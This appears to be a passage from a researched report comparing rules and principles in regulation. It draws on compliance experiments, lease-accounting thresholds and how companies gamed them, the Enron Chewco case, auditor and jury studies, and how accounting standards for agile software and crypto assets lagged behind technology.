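A judge with one case and one question to answer should find it much easier to follow a rule than nursing-home inspectors, who work in teams, under time pressure, with hundreds of requirements. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 American federal judges 50 minutes to decide a fictitious car accident case in which they had to choose between the laws of Kansas and Nebraska. The researchers randomly assigned some judges to a court in Wyoming, where a clear rule applies the law of the place where the accident happened, and the others to a court in South Dakota, which uses an open-ended test. They also varied where the accident took place and which party was more sympathetic.

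In the journal version, Klerman and Spamann (2024) report that judges under the Wyoming rule applied the law of the accident's location about 77 percent of the time. Judges under the South Dakota test did so less than half the time, though that test didn't require it. So the rule probably had some effect, but almost a quarter of the decisions under it departed from a clear instruction. The judges were experienced, had plenty of time, and didn't have many other rules to follow.

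With about 30 judges in each court, a handful of different decisions could change the result considerably. An earlier draft by Klerman and Spamann (2019) reported "stronger evidence that rules constrain more than standards", while the published version calls the evidence weak at best. The draft also found that judges unexpectedly tended to choose whichever law fully compensated the injured person. If this pattern is real, judges may sometimes have departed from the rule because they disliked its result, much as the inspector in Chicago did.

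### Whether people obey specific rules more often

Unlike inspectors and judges, who apply norms to other people, someone deciding whether to obey a norm has a personal interest in the answer. When the wording is vague, self-serving bias should push that person toward a lenient reading, and fear of punishment toward a strict one.

Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested this with 1,620 Americans recruited online. Each participant had to move a circle past a traffic light to a finishing line. They started with 20 points, worth £1, and lost a point every second. The rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds and cost 60 pence. Participants knew nobody would punish them for breaking it.

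In one version, the light went straight from red to green, and 58 percent of participants waited for green. In another, it turned yellow after nine seconds, and 39 percent waited for green. The rule and the money a participant could save by crossing early were the same in both versions. The share who crossed on red did not change. All of the extra violations came from people who waited until the light turned yellow and then crossed, saving at most 15 pence.

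The experiment is good evidence that some people obey a rule only until they have an excuse not to. It doesn't show that principles always reduce compliance, because it made a specific rule seem unclear rather than asking people to act responsibly. Participants also faced no penalty, so they had no reason to be cautious. A lawyer who could lose a licence might respond to the same uncertainty by waiting longer than necessary.

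Some participants also saw a recording of another person's choice. When the light had no yellow phase and the other person crossed after nine seconds, compliance fell from 58 to 39 percent, the same drop as with the yellow light. Seeing someone wait for green raised compliance only slightly, to 64 percent. Combining the yellow light with a person who crossed on yellow reduced compliance no further than either did alone, presumably because people need only one excuse. In a follow-up with 1,606 new participants, Molleman and colleagues found that the yellow light also made people disapprove less of those who bent the rule.

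In experiments reported in *Social norms, self-interest and ambiguity of legal norms*, Feldman and Harel (2008) found that rules and principles had different effects on compliance only in combination with social norms. When participants knew nothing about the prevailing social norms, the two had similar effects. A professional body may therefore get different results from the same wording, depending on whether its members see their colleagues taking it seriously.

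The studies that directly compare specific and general ethical rules have produced conflicting results. *The effect of specific and general rules on ethical decisions* (Mulder, Jordan and Rink, 2015) reports five studies in which specific rules led to more ethical decisions than general ones. Specific rules worked by making it harder for people to persuade themselves that what they wanted to do was acceptable, not by making them fear being caught. But specific rules had no effect on conduct they didn't name, while the effect of general rules depended less on the type of conduct.

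*Should Managers Provide General or Specific Ethical Guidelines to Employees* (2020) describes two experiments in which people responded to written scenarios. General guidelines from managers reduced unethical choices more than specific ones did, although Hassan, Pandey and Pandey had expected specific guidelines to work better here too. The participants' comments suggest this was because people with specific guidelines used the details to argue that there was no ethical problem, while people with general guidelines recognised the problem and were less likely to play it down.

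Both results may come from the same habit of looking for excuses. A rule that plainly covers what someone is about to do removes the excuse, though if the case differs from the rule in some detail, that difference can become one. For example, a lawyer required to check every citation before filing would struggle to excuse an unchecked one. The rule might not, however, prevent the lawyer from filing an invented quotation attributed to a real case, and the lawyer could even feel reassured by having checked that the case exists. This explanation fits the findings, but neither group of researchers tested it with the other's materials.

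Mulder and colleagues found that combining a specific rule with a general one worked no better, perhaps because people interpreted the general rule in light of the specific one. Someone who reads "act with integrity" and then "do not accept gifts" may conclude that integrity is mostly about gifts. This weakens the case for backing detailed rules with a principle if the aim is to persuade people. An enforcer could still use the principle against conduct that the detailed rules don't cover.

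Participants in these experiments had little to gain from finding a gap in a rule and no advisers to help them look for one. Companies preparing their accounts have both an incentive to find gaps and advisers to help, so experiments with accountants are a harder test of specific wording.

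## Do numerical thresholds in accounting invite gaming?

For about forty years, an American company could often keep a lease out of its reported debts by making a small change to the contract. American rules set exact percentages, while the international standard used phrases such as "the major part". Researchers have therefore used lease accounting to study whether thresholds invite gaming and whether vaguer wording reduces it.

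### Why companies wanted leases off the balance sheet

A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes. If a company borrows money to buy a machine, the balance sheet shows the machine as an asset and the loan as a debt. If the company leases the machine for most of the machine's life, it makes much the same commitment, because it must keep paying for years. But when accountants treat the lease as a rental, neither the machine nor the future payments go on the balance sheet.

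Companies liked rental treatment because it made their debts look smaller to lenders and credit-rating agencies. Many loan agreements also limit how much debt a borrower may have. The notes to the accounts still listed the payments due, but the commitment was missing from the totals that people usually compare.

In 1976 the Financial Accounting Standards Board issued four tests to identify leases that were really purchases. A company had to put a lease on its balance sheet if it would own the asset when the lease ended, or could then buy it at a bargain price. It also had to do so if the lease lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's expected life, or if the minimum payments were worth at least 90 percent of the asset's value.

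Suppose a company leases a $1 million machine for seven years, only 70 percent of its expected ten-year life, and pays $174,000 at the end of each year. Money due later is worth less today, so the 90 percent test discounts each payment, typically at the company's borrowing rate. At 8 percent, the seven payments are worth about $906,000 today, or 90.6 percent of the machine's price. The company must record an asset and a debt of about $906,000 each.

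If the company negotiates the rent down to $172,000, the payments are worth about $895,000, or 89.5 percent of the price. The lease then counts as a rental, and the entire debt disappears from the balance sheet. For a company with $2 million of other debts and $3 million of owners' money, this cuts the ratio of debt to owners' money from 0.97 to 0.67. The machine's owner can recover the lost $2,000 a year by charging for each hour of use, because the test excludes charges that depend on use.

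The change also improves early profits. With the lease on its balance sheet, the company's first-year cost is about $202,000, made up of roughly $72,000 of interest and $129,000 of depreciation (the parts don't add exactly because of rounding). With the lease treated as a rental, the cost is the $172,000 rent. The difference reverses in later years, but that may not worry a manager who has to meet this year's profit forecast.

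The company might not even need to change the contract, because the figures that companies compared with the exact thresholds were partly estimates. If its accountants decide that 8.5 percent is a better estimate of its borrowing rate, the original payments of $174,000 have a present value of only $891,000 and the lease counts as a rental.

The incentive was strong because the accounting was all-or-nothing. An extra dollar of rent could add $900,000 of debt. A compute threshold for AI models can create a similar incentive if crossing it triggers many requirements at once.

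### How companies responded

After the 1976 standard, companies that had relied on purchase-type leases used significantly fewer of them, with a matching rise in rental-type leases. Imhoff and Thomas reported this in a 1988 study, which Hunter, Rose and colleagues cite in *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting*.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (2005) reported that, decades later, lease terms still clustered just short of the thresholds that would have put a debt on the balance sheet. According to the magazine *CFO*, the SEC's staff described lease structuring as "an industry unto itself". Robert Herz, then chair of the Financial Accounting Standards Board, had earlier told the magazine that the rules let companies keep all leases off the balance sheet.

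Around that time, the filings of 200 American companies showed about $206 billion of future payments under rental-type leases and $16 billion under purchase-type ones. The larger figure includes many ordinary rentals, such as short office leases, so the gap doesn't measure gaming. Filings also give totals rather than the terms of each lease, so outsiders can't easily count how many leases fell just below the 75 or 90 percent thresholds.

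Still, the clustering probably defeated the standard's purpose. The board wanted investors to see when a company had in effect bought something on credit. A lease worth 89 percent of an asset's value is almost the same deal as one worth 90 percent, but investors saw a debt only for the 90 percent lease.

### The 3 percent test and Enron

Another threshold applied to special-purpose entities, which companies set up for narrow tasks such as buying an asset with borrowed money and leasing it back to the company. Companies preferred to keep these entities' debts off their own balance sheets. Herdman (2001), the SEC's chief accountant, set out the conditions for doing so in *Testimony Concerning Recent Events Relating to Enron Corporation*. An independent investor had to control the entity, contribute at least 3 percent of its capital and bear a real risk of losing that money. An entity with $100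 million of assets could stay off the company's balance sheet with $3 million from an outside investor and $97 million from lenders, even if the company guaranteed some of the loans.

The energy company Enron made heavy use of these entities. In 1997 it created one called Chewco to buy a pension fund's share of a joint investment for $383 million. Enron couldn't find outside investors, so the money came from three places:

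- a $240 million bank loan, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132 million advance from the joint investment itself
- $11.5 million of "equity", nearly all of which the same bank had lent to Chewco's owners

The equity came to 3 percent of the total, but the bank insisted on $6.6 million in cash as security for it. That left at most $4.9 million at risk, or about 1.3 percent of the total. In November 2001 Enron announced that it would correct its accounts. Bringing Chewco and the joint investment onto the balance sheet added between $561 million and $711 million to Enron's reported debt in each year from 1997 to 2000. It also removed about $405 million of profit over the four years. Enron filed for bankruptcy within weeks, though Chewco was only one of its problems.

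Chewco, a partnership linked to Enron, broke a numerical accounting rule, and investigators could show this with simple arithmetic once they saw the bank documents. They had much more trouble deciding whether Enron controlled Chewco, because that depended on judgment. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (Lim and Cheng, 2016) notes that critics of rules-based accounting nevertheless often cite Enron.

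Enron is better evidence that the rule allowed too much. If an outsider had put $11.5 million at risk and taken control, Enron could legally have kept the same debts off its balance sheet, and investors would have been only slightly better informed.

In 2003 the board replaced the test with a broader one, which required whoever bore most of an entity's risks and rewards to include it in their accounts. Some companies rearranged their entities before they had to comply, and seven in a group of 100 of the largest companies mentioned this in their filings. Some of the changes made the accounts more accurate because they passed real risk or control to outsiders, but others may have been largely cosmetic.

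### What auditors let pass

Auditors check a company's accounts and can insist on corrections. In *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*, Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) studied which kinds of manipulation auditors stop. They asked 253 auditors at one large firm to describe times when they believed a client was trying to steer its reported profit towards a desired figure, which is called earnings management. The auditors recalled 515 attempts.

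Managers tended to design transactions around precise standards, as in the lease example, and to rely on favourable judgments, such as optimistic estimates, when standards were vague. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both of these cases. Managers therefore seemed to know which approach was more likely to succeed under each kind of standard.

This is some support for the view that auditors need rules most when an issue is highly subjective. An auditor who thinks an estimate is too optimistic can't easily prove it against a vague standard, but can point to a number if the standard contains one. In its 2003 study of principles-based accounting, the SEC similarly warned that principles-only standards might be difficult to enforce.

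The survey by Nelson and colleagues has a selection problem. Auditors could describe only the attempts at manipulation they noticed and remembered, and they may not have counted a carefully designed lease as one. If so, the survey understates gaming under precise standards. The auditors were also more likely to require corrections from small clients, so how much they let pass probably depended on the client's bargaining power as well as the standard's wording.

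*Do principles- vs. rules-based standards have a differential impact* (Segovia, Arnold and Sutton, 2009) reports a later experiment with 114 experienced auditors. They were more willing to let clients manage earnings under rules-based standards than under principles-based ones, even when they faced outside pressure. Lim and Cheng describe a lease experiment with 97 auditors, in which Cohen and colleagues found a similar effect.

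Investors may not punish companies for structuring leases either. Krische, Sanders and Smith (2012), in *Lease transaction structuring, earnings management, and management credibility*, suggest that people who use financial statements may worry less about lease structuring than about other ways of managing earnings. A manager who stays on the permitted side of a threshold can therefore expect less trouble from both auditors and investors.

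### Whether vaguer wording makes managers more careful

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) describes two experiments in which chief financial officers decided how to report a lease. In the more precise standard, a percentage threshold determined the answer, while the less precise standard used open wording. The officers were less likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet, the more aggressive choice, under the open wording.

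The officers also agreed with one another more under the vague wording. This resembles the nursing-home finding, but the officers had only one standard to apply, so overload can't explain their agreement.

One explanation is that managers can use a number as an excuse. A finance chief who keeps a lease to 74 percent of the asset's life can tell any critic that the limit is 75 percent. Under a vague standard, they have to explain why 74 percent isn't "the major part", perhaps to a regulator who disagrees. Agoglia and colleagues found support for this kind of explanation, including concern about second-guessing by regulators.

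They also varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's financial reporting. A strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but had no effect under the vague one. Companies that must follow a precise standard may therefore be able to reduce gaming through better oversight.

*Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type* (Jamal and Tan, 2010) found that oversight mattered in a different way. The study gave experienced financial managers an incentive to keep a lease off the balance sheet and told them what type of auditor they faced. Under a rules-based standard, the type of auditor made no difference. Under a principles-based standard, managers were least likely to keep the lease off the balance sheet when the auditor cared about principles rather than rules or pleasing the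 client. Jamal and Tan concluded that vaguer standards would improve reporting only if auditors changed their approach too.

These results conflict somewhat, since outside oversight mattered only under the rule in one case and only under the principle in the other. Both findings could be right, because an audit committee and an auditor do different jobs, but neither supports a general claim that principles work without enforcement.

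### Why the experiments might mislead

Vague wording may seem to work better only because people read it as a stricter limit. When Hunter and colleagues asked participants what minimum percentage of an asset's life they would call "the major part", those who had applied the vague standard gave an average of about 63 percent. A 63 percent threshold puts more leases on the balance sheet than a 75 percent threshold does.

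This explanation is incomplete, because it implies that the board could get the same benefit by lowering its threshold to 63 percent. Companies would then have an incentive to write leases at 62 percent, whereas under vague wording they would not know exactly where to stop.

Hunter and colleagues also showed that the effect of wording can depend on how a company pays its managers. They recruited 135 experienced finance staff from the United States and Bangladesh, more than half of them chief financial officers. Participants played the controller of a company that was just short of its forecast profit and would reach it only by treating a lease as a rental. Some learned that managers could sell their company stock at any time, and others that managers had to hold it for at least five years.

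Participants then rated how likely they were to put the lease on the balance sheet, from 1 (definitely not) to 10 (definitely):

| Wording of the standard | Managers can sell stock at any time | Managers must hold stock for at least five years |
|---|---|---|
| 75 percent of the asset's life | 5.60 | 6.39 |
| "The major part" of the asset's life | 6.93 | 5.09 |

Vague wording went with more cautious reporting, as in the earlier experiment, when managers could sell at once, but with more aggressive reporting when they had to wait. Hunter and colleagues suggest that people who expected executives to care about the long term worried less about this year's scrutiny and more about keeping a long-term debt off the balance sheet, which vague wording allowed them to do.

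The evidence for this reversal is moderate. A pattern this strong would arise by chance less than 3 percent of the time if pay made no difference to the effect of wording. But answers varied widely within each group, and neither gap between the two wordings would be significant at the usual 5 percent level by itself. The reversal also became less certain when the researchers kept only those in the vague group who had read "the major part" as 70 to 80 percent. That left 26 people out of 67.

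The participants' explanations didn't match those in the earlier study either. Hunter and colleagues found no sign that fear of being second-guessed by regulators explained any group's decisions. Concern for reporting the lease's economic substance explained some of the difference among people applying the vague wording.

Other experiments give mixed results when the facts themselves are unclear. In *The Impact of Rule Precision, Information Ambiguity, and Conflicting Incentives*, Brink, Gooden and Kohli Mishra (2014) paid participants more for aggressive reporting. Vague rules combined with moderately unclear information led to more self-interested decisions, as critics of principles expect. But when the information was highly unclear, participants became more cautious.

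Hunter and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Peytcheva in which participants saw a picture that looks like either a duck or a rabbit and had a financial incentive to call it a rabbit. When the picture was fairly clear, the type of guideline made no difference. When it was ambiguous, fewer people called it a rabbit under principles-based guidelines. "Ambiguous" may have meant something different in each experiment, and Peytcheva's picture was perhaps closer to the high level of ambiguity at which Brink and colleagues also saw caution. This is only a guess until someone tests both tasks on the same scale.

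### What real company accounts show

An experiment can isolate the effect of a standard's wording, but its participants don't have months to redesign a contract with lawyers and bankers. Real companies' accounts reflect the results of such redesign. Collins, Pasewark and Riley (2012), in *Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards*, compared matched companies from the Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, between 2007 and 2009. Companies using the American standard, with its percentage thresholds, were less likely to put leases on their balance sheets than those using the international standard.

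This finding supports the results of the lease experiments, though companies under the two systems also faced different courts, regulators and leasing markets. Matching can reduce these differences but not remove them.

Comparing companies within the United States avoids some of this problem. According to Lim and Cheng, Folsom and colleagues scored American accounting standards by how rules-based they were, then used annual filings to work out how much each company relied on those standards. Companies that relied more on principles reported earnings that better predicted their future cash flows. We would expect this if managers used their discretion to inform investors rather than mislead them.

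However, which standards matter to a company depends on its business. The standards for derivatives and pensions scored among the most rules-based, and the one for inventory among the least. A company with large derivative positions may have less predictable cash flows than a retailer with a large inventory, regardless of how the standards are written. Careful researchers can adjust for many such differences, but they can't be sure they have caught them all.

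*The impact of principles-based vs rules-based accounting standards on reporting quality* (2019) also compared American companies, with more mixed results. Companies that relied more on principles were less likely to commit financial misconduct, but they managed earnings more through accruals, which record income or costs before or after cash changes hands and often require estimates. Companies that relied more on rules tended to manage earnings by changing their operations, for example by delaying useful spending.

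Changing real business decisions to hit a target, such as cutting research, can be more harmful than making an optimistic estimate. Later accounts may correct the distortion from an estimate, but a company that cut research has still done less of it. So even if rules and principles produced the same amount of gaming, the damage could differ depending on which kind each encouraged.

Country-level evidence is less favourable to principles. Lim and Cheng report that Ahmed, Neel and Wang compared companies in 20 countries that adopted international standards in 2005 with companies in countries that did not. Adoption was associated with more smoothing of profits, more aggressive accruals and slower reporting of losses. But the countries changed their whole system of standards at once, so we can't tell how much of this came from less precise wording.

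The lease evidence therefore supports the conclusion that an exact limit encourages companies to design transactions around it, but not that companies manage earnings less overall when their standards are vague.

### Whether precise standards protect people in court

Vague standards might make managers cautious, partly for fear of lawsuits. Lim and Cheng describe a study by Donelson and colleagues of American shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2005 that alleged accounting violations. Plaintiffs were more likely to cite principles-based areas of accounting than rules-based ones. This may be because a company that breaks a complicated rule can more plausibly call it an innocent mistake.

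Auditors who are sued more often don't necessarily lose more often. In an experiment by Kadous and Mercer, which Lim and Cheng also describe, mock juries judged auditors who had accepted a client's aggressive accounting. Most juries found against the auditor when the accounting violated a precise standard, but for the auditor when the same accounting fell under an imprecise one.

In *Does the Change to Principles-Based Accounting Increase Juror Assessments of Auditor Liability?*, Sennetti, Becker and Lawrence (2011) found that jurors judged auditors more harshly for relying on a principles-based standard. Hindsight bias influenced the jurors, as the theory of principles would predict.

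The two results may be compatible. A precise standard makes it easier to condemn an auditor who accepts a clear violation, and easier to defend one who stays within the rule. If managers and auditors believe this, they have good reason to structure deals that comply exactly, even when the deals mislead investors.

### What the 2016 lease standards changed

The SEC's 2003 study recommended standards with a clear objective, enough detail to apply consistently, and no percentage tests that let "financial engineers" comply only technically. The International Accounting Standards Board and its American counterpart later made the old percentages for leases matter much less by issuing new standards, IFRS 16 in January 2016 and ASC 842 the next month. Listed companies began applying them in 2019.

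Under either standard, a company must put nearly every lease longer than 12 months on its balance sheet, whether or not the lease resembles a purchase. In the machine example, annual rent of $174,000 now produces a reported debt of about $906,000, and annual rent of $172,000 produces one of about $895,000. Cutting the annual rent by $2,000 therefore reduces the debt by about $10,000, whereas the same cut used to remove the debt from the balance sheet entirely.

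The old percentages survive in the United States, but they matter much less. ASC 842 still separates purchase-type leases from others, mainly to decide how a company spreads the cost over time. Its main tests now use "major part" and "substantially all", but the accompanying guidance accepts 75 and 90 percent as one reasonable way to apply those phrases. This safe harbour lets companies with systems built around the old numbers keep using them. IFRS 16 dropped the distinction for companies that lease assets from others, so they need neither the percentages nor the phrases.

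The new standards also introduced thresholds. Both let companies leave leases of 12 months or less off the balance sheet. IFRS 16 also exempts low-value items such as laptops, and in explaining its reasoning the board mentioned a value of around $5,000 when new. ASC 842 has no equivalent exemption, though companies can disregard amounts too small to matter to investors.

A company could try to get under the 12-month line by renting its machine one year at a time. But both standards count renewals that are reasonably certain, so a one-year lease with six renewals that the company fully expects to use would be over the line. The company would need a genuine one-year lease, which would let the owner raise the rent or take the machine back after a year, a much bigger concession than the old trick required.

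Variable rent may be a more attractive way around the new standards. Both standards generally exclude from reported debt any payments that depend on the company's sales or its use of an asset. If the company replaced its fixed rent with a genuine hourly charge, most of the debt would disappear from the balance sheet. But the owner would lose money whenever the machine sat idle, and would probably charge more to accept that risk.

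Comparing lease lengths and the share of variable rent before and after the 2019 change would be better evidence of whether gaming has fallen than a rise in reported lease debt, because the standards required companies to report more of that debt. A new cluster of leases at 12 months, or a shift to variable rent among heavily indebted companies, would suggest that some of the old gaming had taken these forms. Researchers would still have to check whether the owners of the assets had taken on more risk, since in that case the lower debt figure could be accurate.

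## How did accounting standards keep up with software and crypto assets?

Leasing changed little in the forty years after 1976, so companies had plenty of time to find ways around the percentage tests. Software development and crypto assets changed much faster, and the main problem with their accounting was that the standards lagged behind.

### Software costs and project stages

A company that spends $6 million building its own payroll system can "expense" the money, deducting all of it from that year's profit. Or it can "capitalise" the money, recording an asset and spreading the cost over the years it uses the system. If it uses the system for five years, that comes to $1.2 million a year. Investors compare companies' profits, so they want similar companies to treat these costs the same way.

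In 1998 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued guidance that based the accounting for internal-use software costs on the stage of the project. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) later incorporated most of it into its own standards. FASB's *Targeted Improvements to the Accounting for Internal-Use Software* (2025) describes three stages. While a company was deciding what it needed and comparing options, it expensed its costs. While it was building the software, it capitalised them. Once the software was ready to use, the company expensed maintenance but capitalised additions that gave the software new functions.

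This suited the waterfall method, in which developers finish each phase before starting the next. If a company spent $1 million on planning and $5 million on building, it expensed the $1 million and capitalised the $5 million.

Many companies then switched to "agile" methods. Developers split a project into short cycles called sprints, build one function at a time, and change the requirements as they learn more. Suppose the payroll system takes twelve sprints at $500,000 each. In the fifth, the team might decide how to handle overtime, write the code for it, and repair a feature from the second sprint, so all three stages occur at once. One company might decide that its planning stage ended after the first sprint and capitalise the remaining $5.5 million. Another might wait until the requirements settled down after the sixth sprint and capitalise only $3 million.

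The 1998 guidance went out of date gradually as agile methods spread. By 2021 companies and accountants were telling FASB that software costs should be a top priority. The board had added a project to its agenda by July 2022, according to XBRL International's *Three new projects as FASB announces results of strategy consultation* (2022). FASB proposed an amendment in October 2024 and issued the final version in September 2025. Companies may adopt it early but don't have to apply it until financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. Even counting from 2021, the new text took about four years, and more than six will have passed before everyone must use it.

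### What replaced the stages

FASB considered keeping the stages for waterfall projects and writing separate requirements for agile ones. It dropped the idea after hearing that few companies develop software in an entirely linear way and that sorting projects by method would add needless work. Instead, it removed every reference to stages.

A company must now start capitalising when two conditions hold. Management must have authorised the project and committed to funding it, and it must be probable that the company will finish the software and use it as intended. The second condition fails in either of these situations:

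- the software has novel or unproven features, and coding and testing have not yet resolved the uncertainty about them
- the company hasn't identified the software's significant requirements, or keeps revising them substantially

Most of this test was already in the old guidance, which also required a funding commitment and probable completion but added that the planning stage had to be over. FASB's main change was therefore to delete that last condition and explain the others. That alone can't have taken four years, but the board had first considered much larger changes, including a model that would have expensed all software costs.

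The lag probably did less harm than its length suggests. FASB expects companies to capitalise about the same amounts as before for most types of software, and some commenters said the new wording described judgments that companies were already making. Many accountants seem to have been applying something like the new principle while the old rule was still in force.

Software sold as an online service is the main exception. A company developing a novel service can't start capitalising costs until it has tested the unproven features, and must stop once it has finished all substantial testing. There may be little time between the two, in which case most of the cost will reduce profit immediately.

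FASB thinks the new test is less likely to go out of date because it doesn't mention any development method. In return, the board accepts that some companies will report similar projects differently. Commenters worried about this and pushed for more precision. In the draft, the two signs of uncertainty were only factors that might indicate a problem. Commenters asked whether a company could overlook them or had to consider others, so before anyone had to apply the principle, FASB added a small rule that made the two signs decisive and excluded any others. Some board members feared that a fixed list would become outdated.

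However, FASB declined to define "project". Commenters pointed out that a company might apply the test to the whole system, to one phase or to a single sprint. In the payroll example, a company that treats all twelve sprints as one project may have to wait until the main requirements are stable before it starts capitalising, while one that treats each sprint as a project might start much sooner. Disputes about where a project begins could therefore replace some of the old ones about where a stage ends. The accounting firm Crowe, in its guide *ASU 2025-06*, likewise expects companies and auditors to spend less effort on matching activities to stages and more on documenting their judgments.

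Commenters also asked whether the costs of training an AI model qualify for capitalisation. FASB declined to answer because the question was outside the project's scope. Although the board had modernised its guidance for an earlier change in technology, companies were left to apply its general wording to AI training costs.

### An older test that lasted

American companies follow a different standard for software that they sell or license for customers to run themselves. It dates from 1985 and is older than the stage-based guidance, but FASB decided in the same project that it didn't need updating.

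Under the 1985 standard, a company can capitalise costs only after it has shown that the software is technologically feasible, with either a detailed program design or a working model. Agile teams generally don't complete a detailed design, but they still produce a working model and use that instead. This is why the standard remained usable when development methods changed.

The 1985 and 1998 texts were both fairly specific. The older one held up better because it included a test based on a result, a working model, while the newer one depended on the order in which people worked. How far a standard lags behind technology may therefore depend as much on what it specifies as on whether it is a rule or a principle. The working-model test still works imperfectly for agile teams, which may not have a working model until late in the project, when few costs are left to capitalise. Nobody has pressed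 FASB hard to change this, perhaps because many investors don't want companies to capitalise more.

### Crypto assets and the missing gains

Bitcoin appeared in 2009, but for years no American accounting standard mentioned it, so accountants had to find the existing category that fitted it best. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (2022), a staff paper, describes how an AICPA working group did this in a December 2019 advisory guide. The group classified bitcoin as an intangible asset by ruling out the other categories. Bitcoin was not cash, because no government backed it, and it was not a financial asset, because it gave its owner no contractual right to receive cash and no share in a business. Nor was it inventory, because it was not a physical thing.

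Most intangible assets are rarely traded, so their current value is hard to establish. American companies therefore recorded them at cost, wrote them down if their value fell, and never wrote them back up. Accountants took this to mean that companies had to write crypto assets down to their lowest price of the period, even if the price had recovered by the end. Companies had to search several exchanges to find that price.

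Suppose a company buys 100 coins at $10,000 each. During the first quarter the price drops to $6,000, then recovers to $9,000 by the last day. In the second quarter it climbs steadily to $15,000.

| Accounting method | Reported value after first quarter | Effect on first-quarter profit | Reported value after second quarter | Effect on second-quarter profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old US method | $600,000 | $400,000 loss | $600,000 | None |
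| Current market value | $900,000 | $100,000 loss | $1,500,000 | $600,000 gain |

After six months the coins are worth $500,000 more than the company paid, but under the old method it has reported a loss of $400,000. If it sells them the next day, it reports a gain of $900,000. Managers could therefore decide when to report the gain by timing the sale. An investment fund with the same coins would have reported their market value all along, because it followed separate rules for its industry.

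### The American remedy

FASB first considered a crypto project in October 2020 and turned it down because it saw little evidence of a "sufficiently pervasive" need, one of its criteria for taking on a project. In 2021 seven members of Congress and a derivatives trade association asked it to reconsider. FASB then asked the public what it should work on next, and 445 of the 522 responses were about digital assets alone. Most of the 445 backed one company's proposal for market-value accounting. Most of those supporters described themselves as individual investors, sole proprietors or small-business owners, while larger investors had other priorities.

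The board added the project in May 2022. Even then, board member Gary Buesser did not think crypto was pervasive on balance sheets ("a few companies yes, most companies no", as quoted in Thomson Reuters' *Accounting rules will be developed for crypto assets, FASB says*). A board that waits for an issue to become pervasive will always be somewhat late to a new technology. Waiting keeps it from writing standards for fads, but early adopters have to manage with whatever standards already exist.

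FASB published *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* in December 2023, 19 months after the project began and 38 months after the refusal. The standard became compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2024. Companies must now report the crypto assets it covers at market value and include both gains and losses in profit, as in the second row of the table.

FASB replaced one crypto rule with another but left some room for judgment. Companies must list each "significant" crypto holding separately. Some commenters wanted a number, such as the five or ten largest holdings, but they couldn't agree on one, and the board thought a fixed cutoff might hide some of a company's risks.

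It was much stricter about which assets the new rule covers. An asset must meet six conditions:

- it is an intangible asset
- it gives the holder no enforceable claim on other goods, services or assets
- it exists on a blockchain or similar ledger
- it is secured by cryptography
- its units are interchangeable
- the company reporting it, or a related party, did not create or issue it

The words "or similar" allow for changes in the underlying technology. The second condition has caused more trouble, because it excludes "wrapped" tokens, which entitle the holder to another crypto asset. More than a quarter of commenters wanted FASB to include wrapped tokens. The board refused, partly because it hadn't studied the consequences. Commenters who backed the narrow scope noted that it would let the board finish sooner.

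By April 2026 FASB was working on changing that condition. FASB's slide deck *Digital Assets* (2026) reports that companies were piecing together their accounting for crypto loans and similar transfers from several other standards, the AICPA guide, and consultations with auditors and regulators. The narrow scope had helped FASB deliver a rule for bitcoin, but it left companies to work out the accounting for newer products themselves.

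### The international answer

In November 2018, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) also declined to start a crypto project. It asked its interpretations committee to consider explaining how existing standards applied to cryptocurrencies, as IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies* records. The committee published its answer seven months later.

The IFRS Interpretations Committee's *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019) bases the accounting treatment on why a company holds the coins. Coins held for sale in the ordinary course of business are inventory, and all others are intangible assets. Unlike the American guide, the committee's decision allows inventory to be intangible. A broker who trades coins for short-term profit can report them at market value less selling costs, a little under $900,000 after the first quarter in the example. A manufacturer holding the same coins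 as a long-term investment would have to use the standard on intangible assets.

The committee's 2019 answer settled some disagreements. According to EY's *IFRS Developments* (2019), companies could no longer treat cryptocurrencies as financial instruments or devise their own policy for them. But the committee was explaining existing standards, so it could not write a new method for an asset that standard-setters had never considered. The IFRS Foundation's *Cryptoassets* (2026) still gave the same answer in April 2026. The IASB is now reviewing its standard on intangible assets, including those that companies hold as investments. According to its July 2026 staff paper, *Exploring user information needs* (2026), it planned to decide the project's direction by the end of the year.

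### Whether principles shortened the lag

Stablecoins are tokens whose value is tied to another asset, often the dollar. They are a fairer test of principles because the question is how to apply a general definition of "cash equivalents". These are short-term, highly liquid investments that are readily convertible to a known amount of cash and carry almost no risk from changes in interest rates. American companies may group them with cash in their accounts, which makes the companies look better able to pay their bills.

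Companies could apply this definition to stablecoins without any amendment, so in one sense there was no lag. But they and their advisers reached at least four different answers. Some classed certain stablecoins as cash equivalents, while others classed them as intangible assets, financial assets or derivatives. FASB began researching the question in August 2025, according to Deloitte, and has since proposed a clarification, with comments due by 19 November 2026. The proposal would keep the definition and add worked examples based on the assets backing a coin and whether the holder can redeem it directly from the issuer on demand.

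| Technology | When the problem was clear to the standard-setter | When guidance came | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile software development, US | By 2021 | September 2025, compulsory for years beginning after 15 December 2027 | A principle with two fixed factors replaced a rule based on stages |
| Cryptocurrency, US | Considered in October 2020, accepted in May 2022 | December 2023, compulsory for years beginning after 15 December 2024 | A market-value rule with a narrow scope |
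| Cryptocurrency, international | By November 2018 | June 2019 | An interpretation of existing standards |
| Stablecoins as cash, US | By August 2025 | Proposed in 2026 | Examples of how to apply a principle |

The second column is generous to the standard-setters, because companies had usually been struggling for some time before a board took notice.

In theory, principles have the advantage when authorities can interpret them faster than they can amend rules. Interpretation was faster for crypto assets, where the international committee took seven months to interpret its standards and FASB took 19 months to write a new one. But the committee only told companies which standard to use, while FASB changed the accounting that people were complaining about.

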